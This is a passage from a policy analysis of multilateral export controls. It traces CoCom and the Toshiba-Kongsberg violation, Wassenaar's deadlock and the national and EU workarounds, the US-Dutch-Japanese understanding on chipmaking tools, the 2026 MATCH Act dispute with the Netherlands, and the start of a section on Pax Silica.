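|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 1.0% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.3% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.9% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 3.6% |

The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation, and computers accounted for most of that value in the later years. The low refusal rate may mean the committee was lenient, but governments also had little reason to submit requests they expected it to refuse. Some of the most difficult cases never reached the committee in Paris. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt directly with other governments at the highest level.

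The United States had the strictest policy but also filed the most requests, because its companies led in computers. In 1977 it made 419 of the 1,087 requests and objected in 30 of the 31 cases the committee refused. It also missed the deadlines more often than any other member. Some Europeans suspected that Washington was delaying their companies' sales to help American competitors, although slow reviews in Washington would explain the delays just as well.

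CoCom required unanimity both to add an item to its control list and to approve the sale of a listed item. One objection could therefore keep an item off the list, but in the weekly meetings the same rule protected the controls, because any member could block a sale.

Members could override a refusal by declaring a national interest, which they did only about a dozen times in 30 years. It was easier to export without asking for approval. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington at first refused, then changed its mind because a French company was already supplying similar machines. France had never sought CoCom's approval for those sales and would not admit to them. The committee therefore refused the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the sale even though it had followed the rules (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg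 Incident*).

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most damaging known violation of CoCom's rules involved machines for making submarine propellers. The Soviet Union had learned from John Walker, a US Navy submariner who spied for it, that American forces could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers required more precise milling machines, which CoCom members had agreed not to export.

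Early in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba electronics group. Toshiba Machine made the MBP-110, a machine tool that cost $4 million to $5 million and had nine independently controlled axes, which let it cut very complex propeller shapes. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, agreed to supply software for designing propellers and the computers that guided the machines.

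In 1981 the parties negotiated five contracts. Tekmashimport bought four milling machines, with service and spare parts for five years, through the Japanese trading house C. Itoh. In a second contract, it bought the guidance computers from Kongsberg. Kongsberg also contracted with Toshiba Machine to deliver the computers to Japan, where Toshiba would install them before shipping the machines. In the last two contracts, Toshiba and Kongsberg agreed to pay Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

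To get their export licences, both companies said that the machines had only two axes, which CoCom's rules permitted, and would go to a civilian site in Leningrad. Toshiba's application named a model that did not appear in its sales brochures. Japan's trade ministry, which had sole authority over export licences, did not question the application or notice that Toshiba had shipped a different machine. The ministry had 34 inspectors for CoCom's rules, and Norway had six officials for all its export licensing, compared with 488 at the US Office of Export Licensing.

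Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). The French government defended the sales by arguing that the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits. A denial group can be expected to break down this way, as sales by one member lead others to sell.

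Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Western intelligence agencies apparently did not notice until 1985. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow had written to CoCom after failing to get paid for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked out what had happened from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper made the case public in April 1987. It later emerged that Toshiba had sold four more propeller machines, with five axes each, in 1984.

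One Pentagon official estimated that the sales had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. Japan disputed the American view of the damage. The estimate was also hard to check because the Soviet Union was improving its submarines on its own, and American officials changed their minds about which Toshiba machines had made the propellers.

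No American goods were involved, so US export law did not apply. Congress instead targeted the companies' access to the American market. Ten members of the House of Representatives smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Senator Jake Garn proposed banning both corporate groups' imports for two to five years and excluding the groups from government contracts. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and that CoCom's members might cooperate less if the United States punished violations alone. IBM, General Electric, Xerox and other American companies lobbied against the ban because many of them depended on Toshiba's products. Congress included a version of Garn's proposal in its 1988 trade act.

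Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, though there was no evidence that either had known about the sales. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and filed criminal charges against its manager. CoCom could not have imposed any of these penalties because it depended on national governments to enforce its rules. The threat of losing the American market gave Japan and Norway a strong reason to do so.

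### Whether CoCom worked

Lind and Mastanduno see three problems from CoCom recurring in American controls on China: the controls tend to expand, technology leaks through them, and they cause quarrels among allies.

They give three reasons for the expansion: military and civilian industry are hard to separate, governments are tempted to use export controls to punish a rival for unrelated behaviour, and politicians want to look tough. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, for example, Washington urged its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, even those with common commercial uses.

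CoCom's own list did not grow in this way. The Office of Technology Assessment cites estimates of 86 embargoed items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, falling to 170 by August 1954 and 149 by March 1976. The count is only a rough measure, because members could rewrite one entry to cover more goods, but the decline is consistent with the position of European members, who wanted a short list and had a veto. The American list was longer. According to Wrubel, it had 214 categories by the late 1980s, of which only 124 were also on CoCom's list. The pressure to expand therefore came mostly from one member, and the need for unanimity restrained it. A state that controls exports alone has no such restraint, so the warning is more relevant to today's American rules than to a new group that decides by consensus.

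The evidence of leaks is stronger. In the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were trying to acquire foreign technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Soviet buyers also used front companies and bribed customs officials, and some Western companies sold to them willingly.

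The quarrels continued throughout CoCom's history. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop exports of large steel pipes to the Soviet Union, which was building an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It knew Britain would refuse in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling pipe. The pipeline was finished only a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe-making industry.

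A more serious dispute began after Poland declared martial law in 1981 and the United States extended its sanctions to foreign companies working on another Soviet pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually a close ally, complained, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend."

None of this shows how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later used documents from a source inside the KGB to calculate that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six by the mid-1980s. The two estimates for the 1970s differ by at least a factor of two, and both came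 from a department with an interest in strict controls. Neither shows how much of the lead was due to CoCom.

The main difficulty is that the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it obtained. Installing new equipment put factory managers at risk of missing their production quotas. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers change the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the economic system held the Soviet Union back more than CoCom did. But the same weakness may have made the controls more effective, because a country that cannot copy the machines it buys has to keep buying them, and losing its suppliers sets it back for longer. If so, similar controls would delay China for less time, because its companies are much better at learning from foreign technology.

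The case for CoCom is that a delay was worth having even if the controls leaked. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that CoCom had worked reasonably well for nearly 30 years. When it asked European and Japanese officials whether things would be different without CoCom, they generally answered "yes, but not much." They said they would still restrict arms exports but would probably loosen controls on dual-use goods. If so, CoCom made the most difference to dual-use goods, the category that now includes advanced AI chips.

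Through CoCom, each government also learned what the others were refusing to sell, which reassured Western European states that a neighbour was not secretly taking their customers. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have called for a successor, "CoCom's daughter," in which technologically advanced democracies would coordinate controls on Russia, China and other authoritarian states. They cite the joint response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as evidence that such a group is possible.

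Lind and Mastanduno oppose a permanent group because joining would force states to choose sides. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea might decline to join, and Washington might then punish it. However, part of their own evidence supports a permanent group. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, but American officials have negotiated controls on China with one government at a time, and Chinese companies used the delay between Washington's announcement and those of its partners to stockpile chips and machines.

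### Wassenaar and the other regimes

CoCom's members closed it in March 1994, when most of them wanted to trade with Russia. In 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia, took over agreeing on control lists. Like CoCom, it has no treaty and decides by consensus, but its members promise much less than CoCom's did.

Wassenaar does not name any country as a target, and its members decide for themselves whether to approve a sale, even one that another member has refused. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, for example, are on Wassenaar's list, but this does not oblige any member to refuse to sell them to China. Any member can still block an addition to the list, as under CoCom, but it can no longer veto another member's sale.

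Russia has used its veto in this way since 2022. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported in June 2026 that Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major additions to its lists. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and many later adopted such controls separately. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, notes that Wassenaar and similar groups still made small updates to their lists. Additions took a long time even without a veto, so Russia is not the only problem. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, so the group may also be losing the expertise of its most important member.

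Three other groups, usually called regimes, coordinate export controls on weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the mid-1970s, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) from 1985, and the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987. All three admit new members by consensus. In principle they judge applicants on willingness and ability to follow the rules, but Casey notes that politics has influenced the decisions. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s, but its applications to the Australia Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar stalled over concerns about its exports. Russia belongs to all of these groups except the Australia Group.

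Members of the three regimes tell one another when they refuse a licence. Before approving essentially the same sale, a member is expected to consult the government that refused it, which makes it awkward to undercut that government. Unlike in CoCom, the refusing government cannot veto the sale.

### Wassenaar minus one

Officials began to discuss a "Wassenaar minus one," meaning the group without Russia, at the January 2024 meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sets out three ways to form such a group. The first is to expel Russia, but Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion, and all 42 members would have to agree, so Russia could veto it. An attempt might also drive other members away.

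The second option is to found a new regime. But many countries' export laws refer to Wassenaar's lists, and dissolving Wassenaar could weaken those laws. European governments also worry that China would see itself as the target of any new regime. The third option, which willing states have taken, is to leave Wassenaar in place and adopt the blocked controls through their own laws.

The United States and 37 other countries had used the same method against Russia in 2022. Washington required licences for a wide range of exports to Russia, including some foreign-made goods, and exempted the products of countries that adopted similar restrictions. A government that matched the American rules could keep control of its companies' licences and spare those companies from having to satisfy both systems.

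In 2024 states began to do the same for emerging technologies. France introduced national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February, and Britain, Canada and Italy followed by July. Because these governments drew on proposals that specialists had already discussed in Wassenaar, rather than copying a finished American list, they could more easily choose compatible definitions.

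The United States joined on 6 September, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its own rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). According to *new export controls on advanced technologies*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule covers quantum computers and their components, tools for making advanced chips, a transistor design used in high-performance chips, and equipment for additive manufacturing of metal parts.

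The rule requires a licence to export the listed items anywhere in the world, with an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries that have equivalent controls of their own. Eligibility is decided item by item, so if a country controls quantum computers but not a particular chipmaking tool, companies can export the computers there without a licence but not the tool. The exception, set out in *15 C.F.R. § 740.24*, also lets companies move an item from one eligible country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security numbered the new entries in a separate "900 series" to distinguish them from controls agreed in the regimes.

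The exception is a club benefit that the United States can offer with little sacrifice. A country that adopts the control gives up some freedom to export and gains easier access to American technology. Washington can also admit countries quickly. Eleven days after issuing the rule, it posted an updated table that added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). By contrast, CSIS reports that adding a technology to Wassenaar's list can take up to three years.

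In late 2024 CSIS counted 24 technologies and 11 eligible countries, made up of Japan, Australia and nine European countries. South Korea, a major chip producer, was not eligible.

### The EU's own list

National lists cause a problem in the European Union because goods move freely between its member states. If France controls an item and another member state does not, a company can move the item there and then export it. The EU has a common list to prevent this, but EU law allows additions only if they reflect commitments that the member states have accepted in the international regimes or through treaties. A Russian veto in Wassenaar could therefore keep an item off the EU's list too.

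The European Commission proposed a way around this in January 2024. The member states would confirm that they accepted the commitments Wassenaar had been unable to adopt, and the Commission would then add the items under its existing powers. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the member states did so in May 2025. In its September 2025 update, the Commission added a "500 series" of entries found only in the EU's list, including quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object and could extend that period by two more.

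The EU used the method again in 2026. Member states accepted further commitments in April, and an update published on 19 November extended the controls to more chips and chipmaking equipment. The 2025 list covered chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The new list also covers data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's relevant area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test covers efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. For example, a data-centre chip that scores 2,400 on an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a licence. With the same score on 500 square millimetres, its density would be 4.8 and the new entry would not cover it.

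Unlike anything Wassenaar can produce, the EU update is binding law in all 27 member states, including those that had not adopted national controls. But national authorities still grant the licences, so two member states can apply the same entry and reach different decisions about the same customer.

### What the workaround gains and loses

States can get around Russia's veto by adopting matching national control lists, without a new treaty or the end of Wassenaar. Each state can adopt only the controls that concern its industry. Countries outside Wassenaar can join by passing a law, without an invitation from its 42 member governments. SIPRI reads the failure of proposals to replace Wassenaar as a sign that the group still has a role. The matching lists support this view, since specialists first discussed many of the new controls at Wassenaar. If those specialists stop meeting, future national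 lists may have less in common.

The workaround gives the United States more power than it had in CoCom, where its partners could veto changes to the common list. Washington decides which countries' controls count as equivalent and can change the table. The exception therefore resembles a hub-and-spoke arrangement, although it also eases trade among the partners. CSIS warns that if a partner does not adopt matching controls, the United States may go back to applying its own rules abroad, as it did in the pipeline dispute of the 1980s.

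Coverage is another weakness. Outsiders such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel can follow Wassenaar's list, but they have no single list to follow when each participating state writes its own. Smaller companies also struggle with conflicting national rules. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, and describes nearly 150 others as a grey zone with weak oversight. A smuggler can set up a company in one of those countries, whatever the main suppliers' lists contain.

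Most importantly, governments with matching control lists can still make different licensing decisions. Two governments may both require a licence for the same machine, yet one can approve a sale to China that the other has refused. CoCom dealt with this by giving every member a veto over exceptions. Few governments today would accept such a veto over their trade with China. For chipmaking tools, the United States instead negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands over what their companies could sell.

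## Bringing the makers of chipmaking tools into line

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the machines that advanced chip factories need. Since January 2023 they have acted as a denial group without a treaty, secretariat or published text. Because the group is small and no member is hostile to its purpose, it should avoid the deadlock that troubles the Wassenaar Arrangement. Yet by December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that would impose American controls on Dutch and Japanese machines if the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt matching controls.

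### From one refused machine to an understanding

The first restriction required only one government to act. A Chinese chipmaker had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but in 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export such machines to China. *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) credits pressure from the first Trump administration. The Dutch still made the decision under their own law, and China had no other supplier.

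Most other tools have several possible suppliers, which made the next step riskier. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration issued rules to stop Chinese-owned factories from making processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, along with comparable memory chips. The rules listed 11 types of equipment that only advanced factories use, and officials would normally refuse to license them for any Chinese-owned factory. Limits on tools that can make both old and new chips depended on what the factory made, so SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could still buy them for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones.

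Washington consulted its allies and then acted alone. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, it did so because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because the administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

The danger was that allied companies would replace the American ones. The allied companies had mostly stayed out of the categories that US firms dominated, because entering them would have cost billions in research for a small share of the market. Once the Americans had to leave China, a Dutch or Japanese company could hope to have the Chinese market to itself. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States also needed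 the two countries' cooperation on lithography, because their companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main machines in 2019.

In late January 2023 both governments agreed to join. People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it covered exports of advanced lithography machines and included a promise not to fill the gaps the American companies had left. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had not settled all the details. The three governments said little in public, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. But without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether a later sale breaks the understanding or falls outside it, and the governments can disagree about that too.

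### What each government restricted and what stayed open

In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. In September the Netherlands did the same for some deposition tools and for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. Neither government named China as the target, and each kept the power to approve or refuse individual sales.

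Immersion machines became the main point of dispute. They use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV, and a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. They cannot print the finest patterns in one pass, but a factory can expose the same layer several times, although this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips this way with machines of the NXT:2000i class, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. China can therefore make fairly advanced chips without EUV machines.

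The Dutch rules of 2023 left out two slightly older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 Washington imposed its own licence requirement on sales of these models to advanced Chinese factories, citing their American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted a requirement for the same two models, and ASML began applying for these licences in The Hague instead of Washington. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China complained of another loophole, because ASML planned to start shipping a further immersion model, the NXT:1965i, to China by the end of the year.

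Servicing is the larger gap. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, and a factory that loses them will produce fewer usable chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, are allowed to, even for machines they could no longer sell there. A limit on servicing would also affect the machines that Chinese factories bought before 2023, which a limit on new sales does not affect.

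### How an American rule applies to a Dutch machine

Suppose ASML builds an immersion machine in the Netherlands and sells it to an SMIC factory for €60 million. American parts account for €6 million of the price, and other parts were made with American technology. The Dutch government grants an export licence.

The United States could control this sale under two rules. The first depends on how much of the machine's value is American. For most goods sold to China, it applies only if American content exceeds 25 percent, so this machine, at 10 percent, would not be covered. But Washington can lower the threshold to zero for particular goods, as it did for the two older immersion models. The second, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the product was made. It can cover a foreign product that results directly from US technology or software, or one made in a plant whose main equipment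 results directly from them.

If either rule covers the machine, ASML also needs a licence from the US Commerce Department. If the department refuses, the sale is legal under Dutch law but illegal under American law. *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, an explainer from Omroep Brabant, the broadcaster in ASML's home province, points out that this restricts the company without overruling Dutch law. ASML has strong reasons to comply, because it makes light sources in California, buys other American parts and sells machines to American chipmakers. Washington can therefore stop the sale without persuading the Dutch government to block it.

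Allies differ on whether to accept American controls that apply outside the United States. Taiwan publicly supported enforcement of the direct product rule when the United States applied it in October 2022. The Dutch government objects on principle. In written answers to parliament in June 2026, the trade minister said that each country is responsible for its own laws and that the Netherlands opposes legislation that applies beyond a country's borders (Sjoerdsma 2026). An ally can share the aim of a control and still object to who decides on it, as with the American sanctions on the Soviet pipeline in the 1980s.

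The rule can also subject a company to conflicting demands from two governments. Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws of this kind, including a list of organisations and people who help to carry out those laws. If ASML obeyed the United States and stopped servicing Chinese factories, China could put it on the list.

### The MATCH Act

The dispute moved to Congress in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk, the executive branch had made no substantive update to its chip controls since December 2024 and had considered relaxing some. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would write controls on chipmaking tools into law and press allies to match them.

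The Senate bill has two sets of controls. The first applies to whole countries, including China and Russia. It covers all immersion lithography machines, certain deposition and etching tools, and everything that already needs a licence for any of these countries. It also covers other tools for which these countries have no adequate substitute. A Chinese tool counts as an adequate substitute only if China makes enough to meet 75 percent of these countries' demand and the tool is good enough that chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to use it. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt.

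The second set applies to particular companies. It would bar almost any item with a link to US technology from going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, or to any factory of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban would also apply to these companies' subsidiaries and joint-venture partners, and to Chinese toolmakers. The bill also closes the loophole in the €60 million example. It would cover nearly all modern machines, because it applies to foreign products with any American content and to products containing a chip presumed to depend on US technology.

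Once the bill became law, officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. They would have 150 days to secure matching controls from each allied supplier, and could extend this once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls. If an ally still had not matched the American rules, the Commerce Department would control that country's machines directly, restrict how its companies used American components, or both. It would also refuse licences for servicing at the listed factories. Commerce could lift these measures once the ally adopted equivalent controls, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own.

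The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is similar but expires after five years. In June its sponsor, the Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner, offered a softer version for the annual defence bill in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner 2026). The three texts differ in how much time and room for exceptions they allow:

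| | Senate bill | House bill | Baumgartner's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest wait | 240 days | 240 days | 300 days |
| Sales | Refuse licences | Refuse licences | Presume refusal, so exceptions are possible |
| Servicing at listed factories | Refuse licences | Refuse licences | Require licences |
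| Expiry | None | Five years | Five years |

The two texts also differ in what happens if the president does not want to act. The House text requires American controls unless officials certify that every allied supplier has matched them. The Senate text requires them only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. Under the Senate text, an administration that wanted to spare an ally could decline to certify this. That would violate the deadline, but Commerce would not yet have to impose the controls.

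The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bill and two others on AI chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose consent the leaders needed agreed to put all three bills in the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

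That made the MATCH Act likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. But on 4 December the leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. Eastland's sources said that, as a concession, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban.

### The sponsors' case and the allied reply

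The bill's supporters argue that allies are free-riding. American companies have given up sales and servicing in China, while Dutch and Japanese companies have kept some of that business. In the press release *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, also calls the existing rules a patchwork that China evades through front companies. Controls on the whole country would remove the need to work out which Chinese buyers are acting for SMIC. The release quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second-largest and America's third-largest.

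The complaint about servicing is hard to rebut, because the Dutch and Americans treat the same factory differently. The claim that allies are free-riding is weaker when applied to sales. The Netherlands has given up the entire Chinese market for EUV machines, at a cost no American company had to bear, and it requires licences for most of the immersion machines that concern the US government.

Dutch opposition hardened in November. The government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that the Dutch aimed to prevent the bill from passing. Saying this in Beijing is unlikely to have helped the Dutch case in Washington. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, calling the bill coercive and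 warning that it would damage trust among democratic allies, according to Handelsblatt's *Chipkonzern*.

The Dutch also have a legal objection. Sjoerdsma told parliament that under EU law export controls do not single out countries, and that officials must judge each application on its merits. A promise to refuse every Chinese application would conflict with both principles. The conflict may matter less in practice, because the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 under these rules, and the Senate bill accepts any allied policy with "the same practical effect" as its own. CSIS observed in 2023 that the Dutch could start presuming refusal for some applications without publishing the change.

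Other Europeans were slow to support the Dutch. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which relays reporting by Politico, they had hoped for months that President Trump's looser approach to chip exports would stop the bill. When they complained to the White House, officials replied that the bill was Congress's idea. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than have them imposed. In private, he reportedly asked ministers to be discreet to avoid a backlash in Washington. Ricketts said he would not change the bill to protect European industry.

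ASML has a lot to lose, though press reports give different figures for its sales in China. ASML says China accounted for 29.1 percent of its total net sales in 2025 and expects about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The often-quoted figure of a third for 2025 covers only machine sales, not servicing. Servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 25 percent of ASML's sales. If China also accounts for about 20 percent of that business, its share is worth about €660 million a quarter.

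Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but any denial group runs that risk. The sponsors could reply that China is already trying to replace ASML as fast as it can. If so, the controls would hurt China's current chip production more than they would help its development of competing machines.

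Sjoerdsma has also accused Washington of a double standard for allowing some advanced AI chips to be sold to China while asking allies to sell fewer machines. "That doesn't add up," he told the Dutch news agency ANP, as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case. Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 there, but Eastland reports that it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

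One reason to treat machines more strictly than chips is that a chip adds a fixed amount of compute, while a machine helps to make new chips for years. Even so, the United States can no longer say, as it could in 2022, that it is asking allies only for sacrifices it has made first. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would partly address this complaint by blocking sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, so the ban would not by itself end the sales Sjoerdsma has in mind.

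### Agreement, inducement and compulsion

The 2023 understanding shows that agreement can work without a treaty. Within a year of the American rules, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted valuable exports, and each enforced the limits under its own law with its own officials. But Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Each ally also went only as far as its own view of the danger justified, and nearly four years later the allies still had no common rule on servicing.

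Inducement has been tried the least. The Senate bill describes an agreement supported by "positive incentives" as the best way to align allies and requires officials to assess what might work, but it provides no money. ASML's quarterly sales are somewhat below €13 billion, and a fifth of that is roughly €2.5 billion. Not all of this fifth is at risk, but compensating for even half would cost around €5 billion a year. The main benefit on offer is relief from American licensing. Washington already exempts some allied tools from its rules, and Baumgartner's amendment mentions removing those exemptions as one way to press allies that do not adopt matching controls. The United States gives up little by granting this relief, but allies value it only because the American rules exist.

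Compulsion has had one modest success. The United States began requiring licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and the Netherlands adopted a matching requirement within a year. The timing does not prove that the American rule caused the Dutch one, and the Dutch government gave its own security reasons. The American rule was also easy for the Dutch to accept, because it covered only two models and only advanced factories, and they could regain control of the licences by adopting a rule close to their existing policy.

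The MATCH Act would require much more, publicly and under a deadline, and the Dutch are looking for allies against it. Sjoerdsma said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, he intends to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, would not say on 4 December whether he might use ASML's position as leverage. American chipmakers cannot make advanced chips without ASML's machines, so such a threat would be serious, but it would be hard to carry out because doing so would also hurt ASML.

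Compulsion is likely to become less effective with use. Each time Washington blocks a sale because a product contains an American component, European and Japanese companies have more reason to find another supplier for that component. Enforcement also depends on the governments that compulsion offends. Dutch and Japanese officials are better placed than American ones to see what leaves their factories and where their engineers travel, and the bill cannot make Dutch investigators look hard for violations, even though it can require ASML to apply for a licence.

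Stricter controls would also need the cooperation of more governments. Three were enough to control the most advanced lithography machines, but a ban covering older machines, their parts and their maintenance would need at least five, including South Korea and Germany, which took no part in the 2023 understanding. Sjoerdsma lists both among the countries whose companies have a position in chipmaking equipment. Baumgartner's amendment names optics and lasers among the components officials should consider, and Digi24 reports that the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf could be affected.

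The record supports seeking agreement first and using American rules to close a specific gap when an ally can end those rules by closing the gap itself. Servicing at factories that make advanced chips is such a gap. A Dutch licence requirement for this work would treat ASML more like its American competitors and leave licensing decisions to the Dutch government. The change Eastland reported, from a ban on servicing to a requirement for permission, makes that compromise easier to reach, but the bill would still require controls on every immersion machine sold to China.

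## Pax Silica: rings of signatories around the AI supply chain

The Dutch government could join Pax Silica while opposing the MATCH Act because membership did not oblige it to refuse any exports. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the group as a forum where the Dutch and US governments can negotiate, but notes that joining does not resolve their dispute over the bill.

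Pax Silica rests on three political texts, whose signatories form rings around the AI supply chain. The innermost ring has the fewest governments and deals with the most sensitive subjects.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main subject | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation, investment and wider use of AI | Money, deadlines, security duties |
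| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 at first; 26 reported in November 2026 | Secure supply chains and trusted networks | Control list, budget, entry and exit rules |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 at first | Protecting technology and infrastructure | List of protected items, enforcement duties, timetable |

### What the signatories promise

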